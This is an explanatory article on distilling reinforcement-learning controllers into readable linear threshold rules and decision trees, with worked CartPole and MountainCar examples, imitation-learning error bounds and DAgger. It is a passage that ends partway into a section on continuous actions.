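# Turning a reinforcement-learning controller into linear threshold rules, and when the rules fail

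## What a linear threshold policy is and what it means to distil one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. The resulting controller is usually a neural network, which turns measurements into commands using thousands of numbers, none of which a person can read as a reason for a particular command. Distillation replaces the network with a much smaller controller that behaves like it and that a person can read. The smallest such controller makes a single comparison. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and acts one way if the total is positive and another way if it is not.

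### A controller and its task

The usual first example is a pole hinged freely to a cart on a track. The controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated test systems, includes this system as CartPole. Its *state*, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, consists of the cart's position p and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ from the vertical (in radians, positive to the right) and angular velocity ω. The two possible *actions* are a push to the left and a push to the right, with the same fixed force. A *policy*, or controller, is a function that gives an action for each state. According to Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, the controller reads the state and acts, the system moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, and the cycle repeats until the *episode* ends. The total reward over the episode is the *return*.

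According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, each episode starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Every step earns a reward of +1, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), when the cart gets more than 2.4 from the centre of the track, or after 500 steps. The return is therefore the number of steps in the episode, at most 500. The page also lists wider ranges, ±4.8 for position and ±24 degrees for angle, but those only bound the numbers the simulator can report.

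OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the environment to another programming language, lists the physical constants: a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, gravity of 9.8, a force F of +10 or −10, and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With these numbers, the standard equations for the cart's acceleration a and the pole's angular acceleration α are:

```
q = (F + 0.05·ω²·sin θ) / 1.1
α = (9.8·sin θ − q·cos θ) / (0.5·(4/3 − 0.1·cos²θ / 1.1))
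a = q − 0.05·α·cos θ / 1.1
```

At each step, every variable changes by 0.02 times its current rate of change. When the pole is upright and both cart and pole are at rest, one push to the right raises the cart's velocity by about 0.195 and changes the pole's angular velocity by about −0.293. Pushing right tips the pole left, so a pole falling to the right can be corrected by driving the cart to the right, underneath it.

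Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, describe two routes to a readable controller for such a task. The direct route searches among readable policies for one that earns a high return, which usually takes expert knowledge to start from and often works only for small problems. The indirect route, distillation, first trains a network with whatever algorithm works best and then converts it into a readable policy. The trained network is the *teacher*, and the readable rule that imitates it is the *student*, also called a "surrogate model". Fitting the student takes only a collection of states with the teacher's action in each, and no reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that use distillation and 54 that learn a readable policy from the outset.

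### The rule

Write x for the whole state, w for a list of weights, one per state variable, and b for a constant, the *offset*. A *linear threshold rule* computes

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and gives one action when the result is positive and the other when it is not. Only the sign counts. Li and colleagues distilled three CartPole teachers, each trained with a different standard algorithm (DQN, PPO and A2C), into rules of exactly this form:

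| Teacher | Push left if this is positive, otherwise right |
|---|---|
| DQN | −0.5p − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 |
| PPO | −0.193p − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014 |
| A2C | −0.4875p − 0.9811v − 1.09θ − ω |

Suppose a cart is at rest slightly right of centre (p = 0.1, v = 0), with the pole leaning right by 0.05 and falling further at 0.1 radians per second. The PPO rule gives −0.0193 − 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.0014 = −0.1679, so it pushes right, which is the correct direction. Li and colleagues recorded the full 500 steps for all three rules over ten test episodes.

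### MountainCar, and the geometry of a boundary

Four variables are hard to draw. The second test system, MountainCar, has two, so its rules fit on a sheet of paper. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, the position p runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity v from −0.07 to 0.07, and each step updates them by

```
new v = v + 0.001·u − 0.0025·cos(3p)
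new p = p + new v
```

where u is −1 for a push to the left, 0 for coasting and +1 for a push to the right. (Li and colleagues describe the task with the two pushes only.) The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, the goal is p = 0.5, and running into either end of the track sets the velocity to zero. Each step costs a reward of −1 and the episode stops after 200 steps, so a car that never arrives scores −200.

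The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. Its push is 0.001, while the pull of the slope reaches 0.0025 and exceeds the push between p = −0.39 and p = 0.39. A car that starts at −0.5 and constantly pushes right gets to about −0.27 before it rolls back. If the steps are treated as smooth motion, climbing from −0.5 to the goal takes about 0.00166 units of energy per unit of mass, but pushing right over the whole distance of 1.0 supplies only 0.001. A push in either direction adds energy when the car is already moving that way. The car therefore needs to travel about 1.66 units with the engine pushing in its direction of motion, which it can only do by swinging back and forth.

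"Push the way you are moving" is a linear threshold rule with all of its weight on velocity. Li and colleagues extracted a rule close to this one from their DQN teacher: push left if 0.013p − v + 0.0033 is positive, otherwise push right. The rule switches at the *boundary*, the set of states where the sum is zero. Here the boundary is the line v = 0.013p + 0.0033, which is almost flat. The rule pushes left below the line and right above it. At p = −0.5 the switch comes at v = −0.0032, so the rule pushes a car at rest there to the right.

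Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, show that the weights, drawn as an arrow, are perpendicular to the boundary, so changing their proportions turns it. Raising the position weight in the MountainCar rule from 0.013 to 0.05 tilts the line, and the switch at p = −0.5 moves from v = −0.0032 to v = −0.0217. Changing the offset shifts the boundary without turning it, so raising the offset from 0.0033 to 0.0133 lifts the whole line by 0.01. With three variables the boundary is a plane, and with CartPole's four it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in one more dimension.

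Ng and Ma also point out that doubling w and b together leaves the classifier unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, because it can't change the sign of the sum. For example, 13p − 1000v + 3.3 is the MountainCar rule multiplied by a thousand, and it gives the same action in every state. A negative factor swaps the two actions. The rule's three constants therefore amount to two free ratios, the slope 0.013 and the intercept 0.0033, and a CartPole rule with five constants has four. The *margin*, the distance of the sum from zero in a given state, does grow with the factor. Dividing the sum by the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) gives the geometric distance from the state to the boundary, which rescaling doesn't affect. Two rules must be on a common scale before their coefficients can be compared. The CartPole rules in the table already are, because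 the coefficient of ω is −1 in each, so the DQN rule does put about 2.6 times as much weight on the cart's position as the PPO rule does.

### Why people want such rules

Linear threshold rules are easy to inspect. Anyone who knows the MountainCar task can see from the rule what the controller does, and Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, a method for extracting rules from trained policies, cite the transparency duties of the EU AI Act as one reason to want such transparency. The rules are also easy to check formally, because a weighted sum over a box of states takes its largest value at a corner. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee that the PPO rule for CartPole pushes right whenever the pole leans right by at least 0.1 and falls right at 0.1 or faster, with the cart within 0.5 of the centre and slower than 0.1. The sum at the worst corner is 0.0965 + 0.0523 − 0.1 −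 0.1 + 0.0014 = −0.0498, which is negative, so the rule pushes right in every state in the region. The rule can also run on very cheap hardware, because it takes at most four multiplications, while a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes 4,480. Larger students can also be much smaller than their teachers. Saulières describes a set of rules for power-system control with 1.1% of its teacher's parameters. Engineers can also repair a rule by hand. If the angle sensor on the cart reads 0.02 too high, adding 0.02 to the offset of the PPO rule cancels the error exactly, without retraining.

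### Rules for graded actions

Many machines take a command that can vary over a range, rather than one of two actions. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a version of the valley task, the action is any number from −1 to 1, which the simulator multiplies by 0.0015. A threshold rule can be used here in two ways.

A linear threshold policy can choose between the two extremes, full left and full right, which is called bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) sets out the classical argument for this kind of control in systems where the action enters the equations of motion linearly. At each moment the best action u maximises k·u − c(u), where c(u) is the cost of acting and k is how much future reward a slightly harder push would bring. If c(u) is zero, the expression is a straight line in u, so its maximum is at +1 when k is positive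 and at −1 when k is negative. A cost proportional to the size of the push adds a middle band of k values for which the best action is zero. A cost proportional to the square of the push generally replaces switching with graded actions, since k·u − u² peaks at u = k/2.

In practice, trained networks often choose actions near the extremes. Seyde and colleagues found that, on several simulated robots, the actions of policies free to use the whole range clustered at its two ends. On a cart-pole task that starts with the pole hanging down, the policy used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there. When they trained student policies to imitate such teachers, students restricted to the two extremes did about as well as unrestricted ones on every task they tried except a walking humanoid. The argument supports a rule that depends on the sign of one quantity, k, but k is generally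 not a linear function of the state, so the flat boundary is an approximation that has to be justified in each case.

A threshold rule can also choose which formula sets the action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues distilled a MountainCar teacher with graded actions into two formulas, 0.8p + 0.4 and 0.6p − 0.5v − 0.9, and a few linear inequalities that decide which one applies (longer rule sets of this kind take the form of trees). Position p and velocity v are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling covers their full ranges, a car at rest at an original position of −0.5 gets a push of 0.71 to the right under the first formula and 0.92 to the left under the second. The continuous task subtracts 0.1·u² from the reward at each step, where u is the push, and theory predicts graded pushes when the penalty is squared.

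### Two meanings of "faithful"

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), a paper on distilling trading policies, aims for a student that is transparent and faithful to the expert's decision making.

 The word "faithful" covers two different measurements.

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's actions match the teacher's on a stated set of states. When the actions come from a short list, fidelity is the share of states in which student and teacher agree, which *ReShap* (2026) reports. For graded actions, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the average squared difference between the two.

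The other measurement is the student's return in *closed loop*, when it runs the system itself and its actions affect the states it encounters next. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) gives typical figures: a CartPole teacher averaged 500 and its student 488, and a MountainCar teacher averaged −101 and its student −102. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues divide the student's return by the teacher's and look for a ratio near 1. When both returns are negative, a ratio above 1 means the student did worse, as with the MountainCar student, whose ratio is 1.01.

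*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves that if a student disagrees with a deterministic teacher on a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, it loses at most 2·R·ε/(1 − γ)² of return. Here R is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. A student that always agrees with the teacher on those states therefore loses no return, but the guarantee is weak otherwise. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 1% allows a loss of 200, although the largest discounted return available in CartPole is 100. The bound is informative there only when disagreement is below 0.5%.

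Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that reducing a student's error, and so raising its fidelity, does not necessarily raise its return, because small deviations compound and carry the student into states the teacher never visited. A student can also earn a higher return than its teacher. One plausible reason, given in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), is that a half-trained teacher still picks its actions partly at random, while a student that always takes the same action in the same state avoids the mistakes this randomness causes.

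## Choosing the form of the rule

Before fitting a student, an engineer has to decide what kind of rule it will be. The choice depends mainly on whether the controller has two actions, several, or a continuous range, and on how much arithmetic the people reading the rule will put up with.

### Rules for a short list of actions

A controller with two actions, such as CartPole's, needs only one boundary. This form has the fewest constants and is the easiest to check by hand, but its weights describe a particular teacher rather than the task. *ReShap* fitted single boundaries to its own CartPole teachers. The weights for its PPO teacher, divided by the weight on the pole's angular velocity, are 0.15 on the cart's position, 0.94 on its velocity and 6.52 on the pole's angle. The corresponding weights in the PPO rule of Li and colleagues are 0.19, 0.52 and 1. The two sets of rules nevertheless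 performed comparably.

With three or more actions, the natural extension is one linear score per action, with the highest score winning. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print such a rule for MountainCar, this time with coasting as a third action:

```
left  =  0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
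right = −0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

For a car at rest at p = −0.5, the scores for pushing left, coasting and pushing right are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the rule pushes right. If the car is at the same position but rolling left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the rule pushes left. Coasting scores highest only when the car is moving right at high speed, above 0.067 at p = −0.5 and above 0.048 at p = 0.

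The boundary between two actions is the line where their scores are equal. Here, subtracting left's score from right's gives 39.067v − 1.732p − 0.521, so right scores higher than left above the line v = 0.044p + 0.0133. Adding the same formula to all three scores, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, doesn't change which is highest, so the nine constants amount to five free numbers. With two actions, the form reduces to a single boundary. If the rule picks an action in two states, it also picks that action in every state on the straight line between them, so it can't push right at both ends of the track and left in the middle.

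Fitting one linear formula to numbered actions and rounding the result can fail when the order of the actions is arbitrary. *ReShap* tried this on LunarLander, a simulated craft that has to land softly on a pad. Its actions are to do nothing (0), fire the left engine (1), fire the main engine (2) or fire the right engine (3). The formula puts the actions on a scale in that order, so the boundaries between them are parallel and the region for the main engine always lies between those for the left and right engines. With a PPO teacher, the student's return was −258.1% of the teacher's because the craft crashed. Logistic regression, which fits one linear score per action, kept 99.1% of the teacher's return.

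A decision tree with single-variable tests needs no arithmetic at all. *ReShap* distilled the same LunarLander teacher into a tree, and one of its paths runs as follows:

```
if vertical velocity ≤ −0.05
   and angular velocity ≤ 0.02
   and vertical velocity ≤ −0.1:   fire the main engine
```

The third test makes the first redundant, so the path amounts to "if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), argues more generally that such trees suit data whose variables differ in kind and bear on the outcome separately, such as a loan applicant's age, bank balance and existing debts.

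The variables of a physical system usually act together. A pole that leans right may need no correction if it is already swinging back to the left, and a single-variable tree can only approximate that trade-off with a staircase. Suppose the teacher switches along the diagonal of a square. A tree that cuts the square into k equal strips, and tests the other variable once in each, has 2k leaves and disagrees with the teacher on 1/(4k) of the area. It gets 5% wrong with ten leaves and 1% wrong with fifty. One linear threshold rule reproduces the diagonal exactly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a single-variable tree for MountainCar grew to as many as 340 leaves. Some of those leaves were probably unnecessary, since the fitting procedure didn't penalize extra splits, but the contrast with nine constants is still large.

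An oblique tree with constant leaves combines the two ideas. Each test is a linear threshold rule and each leaf is one action. The three MountainCar scores convert almost exactly into such a tree:

```
if 39.067v − 1.732p − 0.521 > 0:
    if 14.355v + 0.558p − 0.684 > 0:   coast
    otherwise:                         push right
otherwise:                             push left
```

The tree and the scores give different actions only near the flag, beyond p = 0.41, in a region at most 0.002 wide in velocity where the scores give coasting. The tree's advantage is that it applies the second test on only one side of the first boundary and can use the same action in several leaves, so a larger tree of this kind can push right at both ends of the track. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour and colleagues (2022) that a small oblique tree can always solve a maze with continuous positions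 optimally, but they note that the proof does not show that such trees are readable.

### Rules for graded actions

If the action can vary over a range, the simplest rule is a single linear formula, cut off at the limits of the range. A version for the continuous MountainCar task, built on the boundary that Li and colleagues found, would be

u = G·(v − 0.013p − 0.0033), cut off at −1 and +1.

The gain, G, sets how abruptly the push changes. With G = 100, a car whose velocity is 0.005 above the boundary gets half the full push to the right, and one 0.01 or more above it gets the full push. With G = 1000, the push varies only within 0.001 of the boundary, a tiny part of the car's range of velocities.

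A continuous controller is already close to a threshold rule when its action is at one of the limits in nearly every state it visits. An engineer can check this by running the teacher and counting the steps on which its action falls short of the limits. Replacing the teacher's action with the nearer limit changes the action only on those steps, but even a few of them may matter. In the swing-up task of Seyde and colleagues, a student that could not make small pushes would constantly shake the upright pole.

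Regions with linear leaf models handle such cases, because each region has its own formula. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give an example for Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links that swims by bending its two joints. Their smallest student has two regions, which one inequality separates:

0.2a₁ + 0.7a₂ + 0.2vₓ − 0.6v_y + 0.2ω₁ > 0.4

Here a₁ and a₂ are the joint angles, vₓ and v_y are the velocities of the tip, and ω₁ is the angular velocity of the first joint. Where the inequality fails, the turning force on the first joint is 0.3φ − 0.8a₁ + a₂ − 0.6vₓ + 0.4, where φ is the angle of the body. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the first region as the power stroke, with the body folded and producing thrust, and the second as the recovery stroke. The boundary is easy to understand on this interpretation, but the formulas inside the regions are harder to interpret because the reader has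 to keep track of four or more weights for each joint.

### When the best controller is a threshold rule

The theoretical case for threshold rules rests on k, the value of a slightly harder push. The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues showed in the 1950s how to calculate it, in what is now called the maximum principle. The two-action MountainCar task, where the aim is to arrive as soon as possible, shows how it works. Treat the steps as smooth motion and write λₚ and λᵥ for the amounts by which the return would rise if the car had slightly more position or velocity. The principle combines them with the equations of motion into one expression:

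H = −1 + λₚ·v + λᵥ·(0.001·u − 0.0025·cos(3p))

The −1 is the cost of a step. At every moment, the best action is the one that makes H as large as possible. Because u appears only in the term 0.001·λᵥ·u, that is a full push right when λᵥ is positive and a full push left when it is negative. The two values change along the path according to

```
dλₚ/dt = −0.0075·λᵥ·sin(3p)
dλᵥ/dt = −λₚ
```

Coasting might still be as good as any other action if λᵥ stayed at zero for a while, since H would not then determine the action. This can't happen on a fastest path, because λₚ would also have to be zero, making H equal to −1, and the principle requires H to be zero along the whole path. Leaving aside the wall at the left end of the track, the fastest route therefore never includes coasting. That route is still available in the two-action version of the task, and it makes sense that coasting occupies only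 a corner of the three-score rule.

The squared penalty on the push in the continuous MountainCar task changes the result, because the part of H that depends on u becomes 0.0015·λᵥ·u − 0.1·u². This is largest at u = 0.0075·λᵥ, clipped to ±1, which has the same form as the clipped formula above, with λᵥ in place of the weighted sum. The best push reaches its limit only when |λᵥ| exceeds about 133, meaning that a 0.001 change in velocity is worth more than about 0.13 of reward. In both versions of the task, λᵥ depends on the whole remaining path, so the boundary where it changes sign is usually a curve.

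For decades this result concerned only ideal controllers. In 2021 Seyde and colleagues asked whether it also described trained ones. They examined ordinary policies and also trained policies from scratch that could choose only the two extremes of each action. These performed about as well as unrestricted policies on several standard simulated tasks. Seyde and colleagues acknowledged that simulation makes such controllers look better than they would on a real robot, where constant full force uses more energy and wears out parts.

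Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a decision tree on the continuous MountainCar task. The sign of the car's velocity determines the direction of the push, as in a threshold rule, but the size of the push depends mainly on the car's position. Varying the force this way reduces the squared cost of acting. For this kind of task, a sensible rule uses a boundary to choose the direction and a leaf model to set the force.

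### Training the readable rule directly

Marton and colleagues trained the tree in that example with SYMPOL, which lets a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjust the tree itself, so it wasn't distilled from a network. They argue against distillation because it optimises a network but then puts a tree into use. The tree only approximates the network, and whatever the tree fails to capture is lost. A person who reads the tree may also attribute behaviour to the network that it doesn't have.

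Training a tree directly is difficult because standard algorithms improve a policy through many small adjustments, while a tree's tests jump from one answer to the other. SYMPOL uses the hard yes-or-no answer when the tree acts, but uses a straight-through operator to calculate the adjustments as if the answer changed smoothly. A separate neural network, needed only during training, estimates future returns.

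Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with single-variable trees that they distilled from networks, using 25 test episodes per method. Higher returns are better throughout:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar Continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
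| Pendulum | −323 | −1251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, against 60.3 and 291.6 for the distilled trees. Marton and colleagues measured information loss by comparing the average return of the model at the end of training with that of the model put into use. They used Cohen's D, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the returns. Values above 0.8 count as large. The distilled trees scored 3.449 and 2.527, while SYMPOL scored −0.019.

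SYMPOL's score is close to zero by construction, since the tree it trains is the tree it uses. A low score doesn't mean that a directly trained tree is as good as a network. On LunarLander the SYMPOL tree was 298 points behind the network, so the limits of the form reduced its return during training instead of afterwards. Marton and colleagues themselves suggest that single-variable trees may not be ideal for tasks built on physical relationships. The loss from distilling also depends on the size of the student tree. The distilled trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which had up to 1,024 leaves, averaged −207 on Pendulum against their teacher's −174, and on LunarLander they beat a weak teacher by 233 to 149. Trees of that size are no longer easy to read.

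Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, trained a more flexible form directly. Each test in their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees uses a single variable, but each leaf is a linear formula over a chosen number of variables. During training, every test has a weight for each variable, and only the variable with the largest weight counts when the tree acts. On a LunarLander task with graded engines, trees with eight leaves scored 190.1 with one variable per formula, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all of them. The last of these has 165 parameters, while the largest network in the comparison scored 298.5 with 68,610. Trees with 32 constant leaves scored only 192.4, which is good evidence for using linear leaves when actions are graded.

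The best-known claim for these trees comes from Paleja and colleagues, who report that the trees outperformed networks by 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters on Multi-Lane Ring, a simulated driving task. Dividing the best tree's return, 1280.8, by the average return of three networks of different sizes reproduces the 33%, but the parameter ratio matches a comparison with the largest network alone. The best of the three networks earned 1239.5 with 3,266 parameters, and the tree earned 3% more with one-twelfth as many parameters.

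The same experiments also provide some of the better evidence for distilling. Paleja and colleagues fitted ordinary trees with constant leaves to a teacher's actions, using DAgger, a procedure that also collects the teacher's actions in states the student reaches on its own. These distilled trees beat the directly trained trees with constant leaves on three of the six tasks. On Figure-8, another driving task, the distilled tree had a return of 1113.8 with 46 parameters, higher than any other method, including the largest network. Distilled trees did far worse without DAgger. On a lane-keeping task, a tree with 256 leaves had a return of −359.0 without DAgger, while a tree with 16 leaves had a return of 395.2 with it. Much of the loss that critics attribute to conversion may therefore come from poor data.

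Flexibility is a better reason to distil than speed, since SYMPOL averages less than 30 seconds for a million training steps. An engineer can distil one teacher into any number of students, and so compare a boundary, a tree and a set of formulas without repeating the reinforcement learning. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 students from networks that other people had already trained. If the aim is to understand a network already in use, training a fresh tree doesn't help, because the tree would describe a different controller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by distilling first and then improving the rules through further training in the environment.

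### Measuring readability

Comparing forms requires some measure of how readable each one is. The cheapest measures count parts. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves, and repeatedly removes the nodes that the policy visits least. After each cut it runs the policy again, and it keeps the cut only if the return has not fallen too far. On LunarLander with graded engines, selected stages looked like this:

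| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, so return doesn't fall steadily as leaves are removed. The spreads are wide enough that part of the pattern may be due to chance. If they are standard deviations across episodes, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 10 points. In CartPole, the same method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its return.

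A leaf count doesn't measure whether the tests mean anything to the reader. According to the study itself, which didn't test the measure on people, a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to understand than a smaller one. A leaf count also can't compare different forms fairly, because an oblique test over seventeen variables adds no more leaves than a test of one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoid that problem by counting the non-zero coefficients in conditions and formulas, plus the number of conditions. Their MountainCar rules score 16. But a coefficient still counts the same whether its variable is a familiar speed or an obscure combination of sensor readings.

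Kohler and colleagues take their definition of readability from Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher. A policy is *simulatable* if a person can work through it, which can mean calculating the action for one state or reading the whole policy. They use a computer's run time per action as a proxy for the first and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the second. The two measures can differ for a deep tree, which may be long to read even though each action requires following only one path through it.

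The measurements are useful only if every policy is written in the same language, because a network that multiplies whole arrays in one optimised operation can look as fast as a two-line rule. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that performs its operations one at a time, like the three MountainCar scores above, and run all the programs on the same processors. Before unfolding, policies of the same type but very different sizes had almost the same measurements. After unfolding, the measurements agreed better with earlier user studies, in which model size made a difference and people found trees easier than equations. No single form offered the best balance of readability and return across tasks.

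The main evidence for the proxies is that they agree with those studies, so the proxies can't settle a question the studies left open. Run time also doesn't reflect some things that matter to a person. A processor multiplies by 39.067 as quickly as by 40, and a program with meaningless variable names runs as fast as one with clear names.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead used six language models to judge readability. Each judge saw two sets of rules for the same task, without their returns, and scored each set from 1 to 5 on fifteen questions, such as whether the regions correspond to physical phases of the motion. On seven of nine tasks, every judge preferred the oblique rules to a single-variable tree. Average scores on those tasks were 3.1 to 4.5 for the oblique rules and 1.6 to 2.8 for the tree. On the other two tasks, the judges split evenly and the tree's average was slightly higher.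 Against Cubist, an older method that combines single-variable conditions with linear formulas, the oblique rules won on eight tasks and tied on one.

These verdicts appear to contradict the user studies that favoured trees, but much of the difference probably arises because the trees in this comparison were usually far larger than the oblique rules. The scores also can't show that people would agree with the judges. Unlike a person, a language model doesn't get tired reading weighted sums, and the oblique rules always appeared as "Model A", which could have influenced the judges. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human survey, and any check of the judges against human opinion, to future work.

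*ReShap* included a test with fifty participants. They saw states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree distilled from a PPO teacher, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. They answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The appendix charts their answers, response times and ratings, but its text gives no accuracy rate, average time or average rating, so it is hard to assess the paper's conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension.

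The study's design limits that conclusion in any case. All participants used the same tree, so the study can't show that trees are easier than boundaries or scores. The tree's variables are sixteen numbers from a neural network that processes the game's images, and none has a meaning a person could name. Participants could therefore answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds, without understanding the policy. They may also have seen a different version of the tree, because the four questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the path that the paper works through in the same tree compares features 13, 7 and 11 with 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. No participant had to work out an action from a weighted sum, so the study didn't test how readable linear threshold rules are.

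## Collecting the states and actions to fit on

After choosing a form for the student, an engineer needs examples to fit it to. The obvious way to get them is to let the teacher run the system for several episodes and record each state with the action the teacher took. Fitting the student to these pairs, as in any other prediction problem, is called *behaviour cloning*.

Data recorded only from the teacher's own runs cover only the states the teacher reaches. A CartPole teacher that balances well rarely lets the pole lean far, so the record holds few examples of a pole at 8 degrees. The student's small mistakes let the pole lean further than the teacher did, and the student then acts on weights fitted almost entirely to near-upright states. This makes another mistake more likely, which takes the student even further from the recorded states.

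### What a small error rate can cost

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate a classical bound on this damage from earlier work by two of them. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the student can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, and it disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. If both start from the same state, they take the same actions and meet the same states until their first disagreement, so ε still applies. The chance of a disagreement during the episode is therefore at most Tε. After the first disagreement, ε no longer limits the student's errors, and in the worst case the student loses 1 unit on each remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most Tε · T = εT².

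With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound is 400, twice the reward available in the whole episode. The bound has the same form as the discounted bound in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ).

Actual losses can come close to this. If every step carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake and the first mistake is fatal, the student completes only 13% of its 200-step episodes and loses an average of 114 steps per episode. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With a 1% error rate, it makes 2 mistakes in 200 items if it always receives the correct previous item, but about 76 by his formula if it has to rely on its own previous prediction.

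### Asking the teacher about the student's states

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as the remedy. In the first round, the teacher runs the system and a student learns to imitate the teacher. From the second round on, the latest student runs the system, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reaches. The engineer adds these state-action pairs to the earlier ones and trains the next student on all of them. After N rounds, the engineer keeps the student that did best on separate validation data.

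The corresponding bound uses the error rate ε on the states the student visits. Its proof compares a series of mixed controllers. In the first, the student runs the whole episode; in the next, the teacher takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the teacher runs the whole episode. Each controller differs from the next in who chooses one action, and the teacher controls every step after it. Suppose a wrong action followed by teacher control never lowers the total reward by more than u. Then replacing the teacher with the student at one step lowers the expected total reward by at most u times the chance that they disagree at that step. Summed over all T steps, the student's expected total reward is at most uTε below the teacher's.

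For ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound is 2u. If the teacher can always recover from a wrong action with a loss of 5 units, the bound is 10 instead of 400. If one wrong action can lose the whole episode, u can be as large as 200 and the bound is 400 again. CartPole has both kinds of state. A wrong push usually loses nothing when the pole is upright, but the same push near the 12-degree limit may end the episode.

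The improvement from εT² to uTε can also be smaller than it looks, because ε changes meaning. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best single student of the chosen form on the pooled states from all rounds. A rule with one boundary might match its teacher on 99% of the narrow set of states the teacher visits but on only 95% of the wider pool, which makes the bound 50 for u = 5.

The proof also assumes that the fitting loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Fitting a linear rule with a penalty on large weights can satisfy this, but fitting a tree can't. Even with unlimited episodes per round, the number of rounds has to grow roughly with uT, which is 1,000 in this example, ignoring constants.

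In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a linear steering formula for the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the teacher and one lap (about 1,000 states) per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all alike and contained no examples of recovering from an error. The DAgger student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

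In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the student consisted of four linear threshold rules, one for each button, over 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned student's data never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned student often ended up in that position and stayed there. DAgger students reached the same position during training and learned to get out of it.

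Later comparisons also favour DAgger. Kohler and colleagues found behaviour cloning less efficient than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. Their students almost always matched the teacher on the classic tasks, but on the robots even the DAgger students fell short on average; better data doesn't let a student represent a policy that its form can't express.

### When actions are continuous

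The classical bounds count disagreements, which makes sense for a choice between left and right. But a student with continuous outputs will differ at least slightly from the teacher in almost every state, and the bounds count a force of 0.4013 instead of 0.4012 as a disagreement. Its ε is therefore practically 1 however good it is, which makes the bounds useless. The natural replacement is the size of the error, but small errors can have disproportionately bad consequences.

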